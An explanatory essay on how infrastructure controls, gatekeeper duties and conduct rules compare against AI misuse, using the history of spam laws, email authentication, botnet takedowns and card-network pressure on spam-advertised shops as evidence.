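# Infrastructure controls and conduct rules against AI misuse: what spam, malware and online fraud show

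## What separates a control built into infrastructure from a rule aimed at offenders?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, include automated fraud and sexual images made without the subject's consent, but exclude accidents and incompetence, which involve no intent. Governments and companies can limit misuse by forbidding the harmful act and punishing the people they catch. They can also change the things offenders depend on, such as accounts, payment services, chips or the models themselves, to make the act harder or impossible. Mail providers, banks, software makers and police forces have used both approaches for decades against spammers, illegal online pharmacies and malware gangs, and researchers have measured many of the results.

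A speed limit is a *conduct rule*, a law or term of service that forbids an act and relies on finding and punishing those who do it. A driver can ignore it for years without being stopped by the police. A speed hump, an example the criminologist Ronald Clarke gives in *Situational crime prevention* (1980), is an *infrastructure control*, a limit built into a system that people must use, which works whether or not they mean to obey. Drivers have to cross the hump every time they use that stretch of road.

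An AI image generator can have both a conduct rule and an infrastructure control. The conduct rule may be a ban on sexual images of real people in the company's terms of service, which the company enforces by noticing a breach and closing the account. The infrastructure control may be a second program that checks each picture and withholds the forbidden ones. How well this control works depends heavily on where the program runs. People can download the image model Stable Diffusion, and Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions could switch off its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. A filter that users can delete is little better than the terms of service, because it works only on those who choose to keep it.

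### The duty in between

Comparisons of infrastructure controls with rules aimed at offenders often overlook rules aimed at gatekeepers. A *gatekeeper* is a firm or body, such as a card network, mail provider, cloud company or AI laboratory, that runs something offenders need. A *gatekeeper duty* binds that firm or body through fines, liability or contract. Many infrastructure controls exist only because such a duty required them.

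The electronic engine immobilizer is an unusually clear example of a control built into infrastructure. It blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key is not in the ignition, which prevents hot-wiring. It went on sale in Europe and the United States around 1990, at first mainly in premium models. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive requiring one in every new passenger car from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) reports that the share of new Dutch cars with the device rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998, while the US share rose slowly. Twenty years after the device appeared, almost 90 percent of Dutch cars on the road had it, against about a third of American ones. The paper estimates that the requirement cut Dutch car theft by about half on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for thieves who turned to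 older cars. The cost was about 1,500 euros per theft prevented.

The directive placed no new obligation on thieves. It also made up for weak demand from car buyers. Van Ours and Vollaard explain that demand was weak because theft is rare (0.5 per 100 Dutch vehicles in 1995), people tend to ignore rare losses until they suffer one, and part of the benefit of a secure car can go to other people. The same is true of much online security, where the firm able to install a control often does not bear the loss.

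Liability can lead companies to adopt controls without a direct order. In the US, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets cardholders dispute unauthorized charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to spend on security. Contracts can have the same effect, as when Visa fines banks that handle payments for illegal shops. In AI, cloud companies and chip sellers probably run *know-your-customer (KYC) checks*, which verify a customer's identity and sometimes purpose before service, largely because US law restricts sales to organizations on a government blacklist called the Entity List.

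A gatekeeper duty is still a law or contract with a penalty behind it, but the penalty is easy to collect because a bank or a carmaker has an address, assets and a business to lose. Spammers and malware authors often have none of these.

### Lessig, Becker and Clarke

The best-known version of this comparison is in *The Law of the Horse* by the legal scholar Lessig (1999), who argued that four things regulate behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world, natural or built. Law and norms mostly work by threatening punishment after the act, while prices and architecture work at the moment of the act. Lessig wrote that "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on." On the internet, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what a user can do, and people can rewrite it.

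Law can therefore act on people indirectly, by changing one of the other constraints. To reduce smoking, Lessig wrote, a government could ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements against them, or make manufacturers cut the nicotine. All four use the law, but only the ban orders smokers to stop. His internet example was a statute that would require browser makers to add a "kids-mode" that signaled to websites that the user was a minor, and require websites to block adult material for those users. Two companies then produced about 90 percent of browsers, so the government could easily have identified the browser makers it needed to regulate. Such concentration creates a *choke point*, a resource that many offenders need and few gatekeepers supply. Lessig expected regulation of code to be the most effective kind online, which he thought made it more urgent to ask how far governments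 should be allowed to regulate indirectly. He believed constitutional law had not answered that question well.

Lessig described how the constraints work but did not explain when an offender gives up. The usual starting point for that question is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which assumes that a person commits an offense when its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. If the offense yields income Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f in money, the expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U is the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. Raising either p or f lowers the expected utility.

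Raising p, the probability of conviction, takes police, judges and juries, while raising f, the fine, costs the state almost nothing. If offenders cared only about the product of p and f, a government could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few severely. Becker gave a reason why this fails. In American data on seven serious crimes, offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, so a rare, heavy penalty deters them less than a likelier, lighter one with the same product of p and f. He added that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty looks excessive. Both points weigh against conduct rules online, where the offender may live in another country and p can be tiny.

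In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) drew a different lesson from the idea that offenders weigh costs and benefits. He proposed measures that target one specific kind of crime and change its immediate setting, so that the crime becomes harder, riskier, less rewarding or less easy to excuse. Steering locks and baggage screening are examples. The standard objection is *displacement*, in which abuse moves to another channel, method or place when one is closed. If burglars move on to the next house, a lock on the first does not reduce burglary overall.

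The evidence Clarke collected goes against the strong version of that objection. He cites a 1994 review by Hesseling of 55 studies, which found no displacement in 22 of them and never complete displacement in the rest. But Clarke also quotes two criminologists, Barr and Pease, who pointed out that displaced crimes may scatter across so many places and types of offense that no study would pick them up, so the 22 studies may have missed some displacement.

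Clarke's comparison of steering locks is more useful, because it bears on why displacement happens. West Germany made the locks compulsory in 1963 for all cars, old and new, and car theft fell and stayed down. Britain required them only in new cars. British thieves moved to older cars, stayed in practice, gradually learned to beat the locks and taught novices how. Clarke offers this as one possible reason why the locks worked better in West Germany, and allows that the German locks may also have been better made. On this account, partial coverage lets an *adaptive adversary*, an offender who observes a control and changes method in response, keep earning while learning to defeat the control. Even good controls weaken over time. The immobilizer worked for about ten years before car thieves found a way to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key.

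### When does an offender stop?

A simple condition puts these ideas together. Suppose an offender earns b dollars a day and continues as long as

b > c + R/T + pF

Here c is the daily running cost. R is the *replacement cost*, the money and time an offender needs to resume after losing an account, domain, bank or tool. T is the number of days until the next shutdown, so R/T spreads each loss over the days between losses. The last term is Becker's, where p is the daily chance of punishment and F is the offender's loss if punished. Arrests raise p and longer sentences raise F. Infrastructure controls mostly raise R or shorten T, though a good filter can also reduce b.

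A hypothetical spammer earns $100 a day, spends $20 a day on running costs, and faces a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a punishment worth $50,000, so the expected punishment is $5 a day.

| What the spammer loses | R | T | R/T per day | pF per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web domain | $10 | 2 days | $5 | $5 | $70 |
| A web domain, with punishment ten times as likely | $10 | 2 days | $5 | $50 | $25 |
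| A bank relationship | $5,000 | 30 days | $167 | $5 | −$92 |

Taking down the domain every other day barely reduces the profit. Wiping it out that way would require a takedown about every three hours. The bank relationship is so expensive to replace that losing it once every 67 days would wipe out the profit. Punishment alone could also do this, but the daily chance of it would have to rise fifteenfold, which would raise the chance of punishment within a year from under 4 percent to about 42 percent. Few police forces achieve that rate against offenders abroad.

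Offenders can adapt by opening several bank accounts in advance, which lowers R, or disguising their sales, which lengthens T. They can also grow. A gang that brings in $1,000 a day through the same bank, at the same running cost, would still clear about $808, so a control that ruins small operators may leave a few large ones in business. Offenders can also switch to another channel if it is profitable, which is displacement in the model's terms. Becker's rule is stricter in that it also subtracts what the offender could earn honestly, so someone who could earn $80 in a legal job has no reason to continue for a $70 profit. The term pF treats offenders as neutral about risk. If Becker was right that they like risk, rare punishments deter even less than the table implies.

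The condition does not apply to offenders who are not seeking money. A state pays R out of a budget, and its own police will not arrest its hackers. A terrorist who expects to die gives F no weight. A stalker wants to reach one person, so there is no income to compare with anything, although a stalker who lives near the victim and holds a job may be easier to find and punish than any spammer. Infrastructure controls can still work on such offenders by blocking or exposing the act, but not by removing profit. Airline hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began screening passengers and bags in the early 1970s. Clarke credits screening with part of the drop but grants that some hijackers may have turned to car bombs or hostage-taking without researchers noticing. When a New Jersey phone company introduced Caller-ID, which shows the caller's number, obscene and annoying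 calls fell by about a quarter. Clarke suggests that many obscene callers picked on women they knew and had no reason to start dialing strangers elsewhere.

### An early statement of the AI question

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) divide AI misuse into steps that they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the capabilities to do harm and uses them, the harm reaches its victims, and society responds. Interventions can come at any point, by restricting the capability, reducing the harm or punishing the offender afterwards. These steps do not map neatly onto conduct rules and infrastructure controls. A mail filter and a limit on who can buy chips are both infrastructure controls, but the filter reduces harm late in the chain, while the limit restricts capabilities early.

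Anderljung and Hazell prefer, by default, to intervene at the later stages of misuse, because more is known by then. A question about how to break into a particular network may come from a criminal or from the security staff who defend it, and a chatbot's developer often cannot tell which. Restricting the chatbot's capabilities affects both. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio compares the share of that harm the restriction prevents with the share of that value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys in value.

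A hypothetical example shows how demanding the test is. Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate requests, and a filter blocks 90 percent of misuses and 3 percent of legitimate requests. The filter is thirty times as likely to block a misuse as a legitimate request, yet it passes the test only if the harm from the average misuse is more than about 33 times the benefit of the average legitimate request. If there is one misuse per 100,000 legitimate requests, the harm must be over 3,300 times the benefit. Anderljung and Hazell made no such estimates for real systems and listed them as work for others.

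They conclude that restrictions are warranted when the later stages cannot cope, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction is possible. The case is mixed for spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. A phishing email looks much like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write one would also refuse a lot of ordinary work. They suspect that better screening at the receiving end will do the most good. They still favor keeping advanced models behind an *API*, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers, so that the provider can log suspicious requests and investigate repeat offenders.

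Anderljung and Hazell's strongest case for restricting access to AI models is toxic chemicals, where defense is difficult and punishment comes too late. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalizes toxicity. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell want such models behind an API, with filters on toxic outputs and an approval process for researchers who need them. The example also weakens their case, because the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, and a determined person could do the same. They accept this but argue that reducing the number of people capable of causing harm is still worthwhile. They also think controls outside AI probably matter more here, such as requiring custom chemical synthesis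 companies to screen orders.

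## Did spam laws or changes to email do more against spam?

Spam is bulk email that its recipients did not ask for, ranging from legal advertising to fraud. Lawmakers and mail engineers have both worked against it for more than twenty years, so it offers one of the best available comparisons between conduct rules and infrastructure controls. The laws changed how identifiable companies send marketing mail but had little effect on spammers who hide their identities. Changes to the mail system did the most to keep those spammers' messages away from readers.

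### What the CAN-SPAM Act did

Congress passed the Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM, in December 2003, and it took effect on January 1, 2004. It lets companies email strangers without asking them first. Each company must give accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a valid postal address and a working way to opt out. Sexually explicit advertising needs a warning in the subject line. The Act also created five federal crimes, including hijacking someone else's computer to send bulk mail. Out-Law put the maximum penalties at $6 million and five years in prison.

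The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act along with the Justice Department, other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers. People who only receive spam cannot sue. According to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the agency brought 20 cases in the first two years, and the other enforcers brought more than 30. Internet providers sued just over 100 named defendants and more than 580 unidentified ones.

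That second number points to the main difficulty. The FTC told Congress that spam investigators face three hurdles: finding the spammer, proving that person legally responsible, and collecting any money. In one early case it settled for $485,000 against a suspended judgment of $5.9 million. It saw little use in the Act's tripled damages for the worst offenders because most of them could not have paid the original sum. The FTC's largest CAN-SPAM penalty, $2.95 million, did not come until a 2024 case against Verkada, a security camera company that was easy to find and was accused of flooding potential customers with marketing email.

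MX Logic, an email security firm, checked a random sample of 10,000 spam messages a week throughout 2004 and found that 97 percent violated the CAN-SPAM Act. *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (Internet News, 2005) reported that compliance ranged from 0.54 percent in July to 7 percent in December. Shortly before the Act's third anniversary, InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that compliance had stayed below 1 percent in every month that year. MX Logic sold spam filters, so it had a reason to publicize the law's failure. Its sample also covered only what the firm classed as spam, so it may have left out lawful commercial email such as retailers' newsletters.

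The FTC judged the Act more favorably in 2005. Its staff studied 100 leading online retailers and found that all of them offered an opt-out and 89 percent honored it. But the agency assessed each part of the Act by whether it had set good practice for legitimate marketers and helped enforcers sue spammers, and a law can do both without reducing spam. The FTC did find that less spam was reaching inboxes, and it credited better anti-spam technology. It reviewed its CAN-SPAM regulations again in *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019) and left them unchanged. Of the 92 public comments it considered, 19 explicitly supported the rule and six asked for repeal.

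The criminologist Alex Kigerl has done the most careful work on whether the Act deterred spammers. In *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (2010), he found no observable effect on the amount of spam sent and received, or on the amount sent from within the United States. For *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), he compared the monthly volume of spam, in a set of 5.5 million messages from 1998 to 2013, with news reports of enforcement. He again saw no obvious change when the Act began, but months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam, as did months in which spammers spent more days in detention. Fines made no difference. More news stories about detentions were associated with more spam, and Kigerl guesses that very short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

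These correlations come from a single series, and some may be due to chance, since several measures of enforcement were tested. But they fit Becker's finding that offenses respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. Spam made up most of the world's email, and with only fifty-odd cases in two years, spammers were very unlikely to be convicted.

### Was the law too weak to be a fair test?

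Rebecca Coyne, in *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (2026), argues that Congress chose a weak law and that people drew the wrong lesson from its failure. Thirty-six states had passed anti-spam laws before CAN-SPAM. Twenty-two of them required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which would have made advertising easy to filter, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware banned commercial email to anyone who had not agreed to receive it, a rule known as opt-in. CAN-SPAM overrode these laws, except where they dealt with deception, and replaced them with a national opt-out rule.

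Recipients have to opt out of one sender at a time, while an extra message costs the sender almost nothing. Congress gave the FTC no added money or staff to enforce the Act. Businesses whose employees received large amounts of spam had the means to sue but no right to. Coyne notes that Congress banned unsolicited faxes outright in 1991 and the courts upheld the ban, so a stricter rule for email was at least conceivable. She accepts that spam is hard to trace and that no state had a complete answer. But she objects that the federal law stopped states from finding out what would work, and she sees the same danger in current attempts to override state AI laws.

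The spammers' locations give her case some support. Cloudmark, which sells mail filters, reported in *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM* that more than half of the spammers on a well-known public register of spam operations were based in the United States. American courts could have reached many of them, so spammers living abroad cannot be the whole explanation.

Australia and Canada passed laws closer to the one Coyne has in mind. Australia's Spam Act took effect in April 2004 with an opt-in rule and penalties of up to A$1.1 million a day. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, reported soon afterwards that several well-known Australian spammers had almost stopped and at least one had left the country. Australia was among the ten largest sources of spam in 2003 and ranked 44th by 2013 (Barwick 2013, *Spam Act notches up 10 years*). By then the regulator had carried out 126 investigations and won almost A$30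 million in penalties in three court cases.

A fall in rank can also mean that other countries' spam grew faster. Still, Australia's drop was large and began early. An Australian minister quoted by Government Technology said the country had already gone from 10th to 23rd by the government's first review of the law. But Australians still received spam from abroad, which the regulator told a Senate hearing in 2010 remained a problem, both legally and practically (IAPP 2010). An industry adviser quoted by Barwick compared the law to clearing your own backyard while "the neighbours are still free to throw trash over the fence."

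Canada's opt-in law came into force in July 2014, with fines of up to C$10 million per violation for companies. Within a year, spam sent from Canada had dropped by 37 percent and all email received by Canadians by 29 percent, according to Cloudmark's figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada*. Cloudmark thought the drop in received email came largely from marketing mail that was not technically spam but lacked the consent the law required. The share of received mail that was spam did not change significantly, according to MarTech's *Sad To See You Go*.

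If total mail fell by 29 percent and the share of spam held steady, the amount of spam also fell by about 29 percent, contrary to MarTech's conclusion that Canadians were getting about as much spam as before. The law probably cannot explain the whole drop. More than half of the spam Canadians received came from the United States, and Cloudmark did not compare Canada with a country that lacked such a law.

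Enforcement has been thin in Canada as well. *Enforcement Highlights* (2024), from the Canadian telecommunications regulator (CRTC), reports penalties totaling just over C$3.2 million in almost ten years. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the regulator received 189,908 spam reports, sent 11 warning or information letters and 96 demands for documents, and listed no fines among its enforcement measures. The government also suspended the part of the law that would have let recipients sue, shortly before it was due to take effect in 2017. So nobody has yet tried the combination Coyne describes, with opt-in, private lawsuits and a well-funded enforcer.

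Coyne is right that CAN-SPAM was a poor test of what law can do about marketing mail, since stricter laws reduced it. There is much weaker evidence that a better-drafted rule would have helped against the pill sellers and fraudsters who ignored all three countries' laws, and Kigerl's results suggest that such a rule would have needed to carry long prison sentences.

### Closing the open doors

SMTP, the protocol that carries email, dates from a time when the people running mail servers mostly trusted each other. It lets a sender write any name in the From line. Many early servers were also *open relays*, which forwarded mail for anybody. A spammer could send one message and a long list of addresses to a stranger's server, which would then send a copy to each address. In 1998 Sendmail, then the dominant mail server program, began to block this forwarding unless the administrator switched it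 on. Other programs did the same, and the FTC and its foreign counterparts pressed the owners of old servers to secure them.

The FTC reported that by 2005 the use of open relays had declined and spammers had turned to *botnets*, networks of infected home and office computers under one operator's control. Estimates of the share of spam sent through these computers ranged from 48 to 80 percent.

Internet providers countered botnets by blocking port 25, the channel that mail servers use to send each other mail. A home computer normally gives its outgoing mail to the provider's server, which passes it on through port 25. An infected computer skips that server and connects directly to the recipient's. If the provider blocks port 25 for home customers, the infected computer has to go through the provider's server, where the provider can scan its mail and cap the number of messages it sends. One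 provider told the FTC that after it took both steps, spam from infected machines on its network fell almost to zero. Customers who run their own mail servers need an exemption or a different port, which is a small inconvenience.

Infected machines could still send spam through any of the world's more than 10,000 internet providers that did not block port 25. A provider that blocks it pays for the change and handles the complaints, while the benefit goes to other providers' customers. Dutch car buyers had much the same reason not to pay for immobilizers until the European Union required them.

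### Sorting mail at the receiving end

The recipient's mail provider, by contrast, benefits from its own spending, which may be why controls at the receiving end spread faster. A shared blocklist is the cheapest. When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the computer's IP address in a list that an organization such as Spamhaus maintains, and refuses the connection if the address is there. Some lists cover machines known to be infected. Others cover home connections that should not be delivering mail directly, which serves the same purpose as a port 25 block without needing help from the sender's provider. Some providers told the FTC that they rejected more than 80 percent of incoming mail at the point of connection.

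The remaining mail goes to a filter that scores its content. The statistical filters that became popular in the early 2000s learn from mail that people have already sorted. For each word, the filter divides how often the word appears in spam by how often it appears in wanted mail, and multiplies the odds that the message is spam by the result. For example, a message containing "pills" and "free" might start with even odds of being spam. If "pills" appears in 5 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of wanted mail, it multiplies the odds by 50. If "free" appears in 20 percent of spam and 5 percent of wanted mail, it multiplies them by 4. The odds are then 200 to 1, a 99.5 percent probability of spam.

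Suppose the message also contains a colleague's name, which is twenty times as common in the recipient's wanted mail as in spam. The odds that the message is spam drop to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent, and a filter that blocks only above 95 percent lets it through. Spammers therefore learned to pad their messages with innocent words, and filters have to keep learning from new mail.

In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted email addresses on the internet for spammers to collect and then watched what arrived at two free webmail services. Filters stopped 86 percent of the spam at one service and 95 percent at the other. Lyris, a maker of email marketing software, found that American mail domains wrongly filtered 3.3 percent of legitimate mail in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 percent in the second.

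Filters reduce the spammer's income, which is b in the condition for when an offender stops. Cloudmark says filters are the main reason people see less illegal spam, and that it is much harder to live off spam when only one or two percent of it arrives. But filters also give spammers a reason to send more. If 2 percent of messages get through where all of them used to, a spammer has to send 50 times as many to reach the same number of readers, and with a botnet the extra messages are nearly free. Better filters can therefore reduce the spam that people see while increasing the spam that providers have to process.

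### Checking one forged message

Blocklists and filters do not establish who sent a message. In 2005 the FTC thought that authentication, which checks whether mail comes from the domain it names, was the most promising tool against anonymous spammers. The authentication system in use today has three parts.

A criminal who owns the domain deals.example can send a message that appears to come from alerts@bank.example. An email carries two sender addresses. The reader sees the one in the From line, and mail servers use the other as a return address.

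The first check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a list of the machines allowed to send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it. If the criminal put bank.example in the return address, the check fails, because the criminal's machine is not on the bank's list. But the criminal can put deals.example there instead and publish a list that includes that machine. SPF then passes, and the reader still sees the bank's name.

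The second check is DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server uses a secret key to attach a digital signature, which names the signing domain and covers the text and some of the headers. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key and confirms that the signature is genuine and nobody has altered the signed parts. The criminal cannot sign as bank.example without the bank's secret key, but can easily add a valid signature as deals.example.

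DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes the gap by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeded for the domain that the reader sees in the From line. Here both succeeded for deals.example, but the From line shows bank.example, so the message fails. The receiving server then looks up the bank's published instruction for such failures, which can be to do nothing, put the message in the spam folder or reject it. The bank can also ask for reports on mail that uses its name.

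| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mail from the bank | Passes for the bank | Passes for the bank | Passes |
| Forgery sent through the criminal's own domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails |
| Mail openly sent from a look-alike domain the criminal bought | Passes for the look-alike | Passes for the look-alike | Passes |

The last row is the biggest limit. Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. Look-alike domains are cheap, and the CRTC's *Enforcing Canada's Anti-Spam Legislation (CASL)* (2026) now warns that the companies that register them can be liable if they knowingly or negligently help phishing. This adds a duty for gatekeepers to a law that began as a rule for senders. Spam from an ordinary webmail account also passes all three checks, and eWeek's *5 Years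 After CAN-SPAM* describes losing some enthusiasm for authentication because of this problem. Legitimate mail can also fail the checks. Forwarding often breaks SPF because the forwarding machine is not on the original sender's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature.

For years many domain owners did not set up email authentication. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require it of large senders from February 2024. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. They must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy (which can be set to take no action), offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail, process unsubscribe requests within two days, and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. Google may delay or reject mail that breaks the rules, or send it to the spam folder.

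Part of this repeats CAN-SPAM, but with a much quicker penalty. CAN-SPAM gives senders ten business days to act on an opt-out, and in 2019 the FTC declined to shorten that deadline, partly because of the burden on small businesses. Two mail companies set a two-day deadline for the largest senders without any legislation.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. This is the best available measure of the change, but it doesn't measure spam, because the count falls both when a legitimate company fixes its settings and when a spammer sets up authentication for a throwaway domain. The change still helps, because receiving servers can now tie more mail to a domain and judge the domain by its record.

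### What happened when McColo went offline

These controls operate continuously, but a single disconnection can also disrupt botnets, as happened with McColo, a hosting company in California. Its customers included fake pharmacies, sites with images of child sexual abuse, and the operators of six major botnets, who kept their control servers there. Earlier complaints had no effect. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. The botnets' computers remained infected but stopped receiving orders.

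Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent immediately after the McColo shutdown. Other reports put the drop anywhere from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from organizations that counted spam only after blocklists had rejected much of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found a similar pattern at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Mail to addresses that did not exist dropped from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000, and blocklisted mail fell by more than spam as a whole. Much of the spam that disappeared was already easy for existing controls to catch, so people with good filters would have noticed less change than the headlines suggested.

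McColo got back online for a few hours through another carrier, and its botnets started sending again. Two of the largest, Rustock and Srizbi, returned in late November by other means. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reported estimates that put spam by December at between less than half and two-thirds of its old level. By the second half of March 2009 it had returned to its old level, according to Google's data in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If volume fell by 60 percent and climbed back steadily over those four months, the disconnection removed about five weeks' worth of spam.

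That was a large effect for two companies dropping one customer, but the operators had to replace what they lost only once. A Google employee quoted by eWeek said the data suggested that spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid another shutdown like McColo's. Police have since seized botnet servers, which can do more damage if they also take control of the infected machines away from the operator.

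### What is left

Coyne puts spam at an estimated 160 billion messages a day, nearly half of all email. *Canada's anti-spam legislation*, from the country's industry ministry, ISED, puts the share at 45.1 percent in 2021. MX Logic measured 77 percent in 2004, according to Government Technology's *States, Companies Begin to Can Spam*. These figures are only roughly comparable because firms count spam in different ways.

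Far less spam reaches the reader. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. If half of incoming mail is spam and the filter stops 99.9 percent of it, about one message in a thousand in the inbox is spam. Google decides what counts as spam, so its figure leaves out unwanted mail that it does not recognize.

Some of the abuse has changed form or moved to other channels. Reported phishing attacks rose from 176 in January 2004 to 14,135 in July 2005, while the FTC saw ordinary advertising spam level off. Text messages now make up 34 percent of the detailed complaints that Canadians file online about spam, and email makes up 60 percent. *Canada's anti-spam legislation Performance Measurement Report 2024-2025* (Government of Canada, 2025) cites an OECD figure that more than half of spam and malicious email is now AI-generated. Fluent, varied text probably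 weakens filters that judge wording, but it doesn't help a message get past a blocklist or a DMARC check.

Spam that arrives can still be profitable. A spammer who sells pills or fake watches needs only a few buyers per million messages and a bank that will process their card payments.

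## What happened when card networks cut off illegal online shops?

The shops that spam advertised around 2010 mostly sold unlicensed drugs, pirated software and fake luxury watches, and their customers paid by card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites one large online pharmacy that took more than 95 percent of its revenue through card networks. A seller who could no longer accept cards lost nearly all income. From late 2011, Visa and the owners of copied brands went after the shops through the banks that handled their card payments. Most sellers of pirated software closed. Pharmacies lost money and customers, but many stayed open by moving to new banks.

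### How a card payment works

A card payment involves five parties: the customer, the customer's bank, which issued the card, the card network (such as Visa), the shop, and the shop's bank, called the *acquiring bank*. When the customer types in a card number, the shop sends it to the acquiring bank along with the price. The acquiring bank asks the customer's bank, through the network, to approve the purchase. If the customer's bank agrees, it sets the money aside and about a day later transfers it to the acquiring bank, which pays the shop.

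Customers can dispute a payment months later, and if the shop has vanished by then, its acquiring bank bears the cost. Banks therefore charge shops in risky trades more. An ordinary shop may pay under 2 percent of its revenue in fees, and a high-risk one 10 percent or more. The bank or payment company also commonly holds back 10 percent of a high-risk shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If the bank closes the account over a complaint of illegal sales, the shop may never get that money.

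Most spammers never dealt with a bank themselves. They worked on commission for *affiliate programs*, businesses that ran the shops, collected the payments and arranged delivery. The commission on drugs was typically 40 percent. One program's bank account could support many spammers, and all of them stopped earning from that program when the account closed.

### Three banks for 95 percent of the spam

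In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which of a spam business's suppliers would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected 969 million web addresses, almost all from spam. They grouped the shops at those addresses by the text of their pages and identified 45 affiliate programs selling drugs, software or replica goods. They then tried to place 120 orders from these shops, and 76 passed authorization. A specialist card issuer gave them the records of each payment, which identified the shop's bank.

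The test purchases went through only 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payment for over 95 percent of the goods advertised by spam, weighted by spam volume rather than sales. This figure assumes that all of a program's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases nearly always confirmed.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain within minutes, for under $1 if bought in bulk, and rent a virtual server for $30 a month. Levchenko and colleagues found no payment company that would open an account in less than five days, even among those that specialized in handling payments for risky shops. McCoy and colleagues wrote that a seller who lost a bank might spend weeks finding another, and in many cases could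 forfeit more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

Restricting the supply of domains can push spammers to another source when replacements are easy to get. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) describes how the Chinese domain registry began checking buyers' identities, limited how many names each could own and raised the price from about one dollar to about ten. Spammers almost stopped registering Chinese domains and moved to Russian ones.

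The amount a bank withholds grows with the seller's revenue. The spam gang in the earlier example could survive losing its bank because it earned ten times as much while the cost of replacing the bank stayed the same. A pharmacy with sales of about $1.7 million a month would have $1 million tied up if its bank withheld 10 percent for 180 days, and one twice that size would have $2 million at risk. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, wrote in a reader comment on Krebs on Security (2012) that pharmacy programs kept only 10 to 20 percent of their revenue as profit. If complaints close every account before any withheld money comes due, and the bank keeps it, the seller loses 10 percent of revenue, which is between half and all of its profit, before fines or lost sales.

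Still, shutting off a few banks once was not enough, because the sellers who relied on a small number of banks in 2010 could move to others. In February 2011 the Latvian bank closed virtually all its accounts for such shops, and sellers also largely left the Azerbaijani bank that had handled payments for the most spam. They found other banks in Azerbaijan, Mauritius and Georgia. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues saw 30 banks process payments for the programs they followed, though five of these handled only one or two purchases.

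### Visa's rules and the banks

Laws against the shops had little effect on the people running them. Many worked from Russia or nearby countries, and Levchenko and colleagues doubted that selling the goods was illegal in every country where the banks were located. They noted that police had shut down some affiliate programs, but only where the police had jurisdiction.

However, the banks had contracts with Visa that, according to Krebs on Security, barred shops from selling anything illegal in the buyer's country. A bank in Azerbaijan could therefore face a penalty for a sale that broke American law, even if it was legal in Azerbaijan. These contracts imposed a gatekeeper duty in places the conduct rule did not reach.

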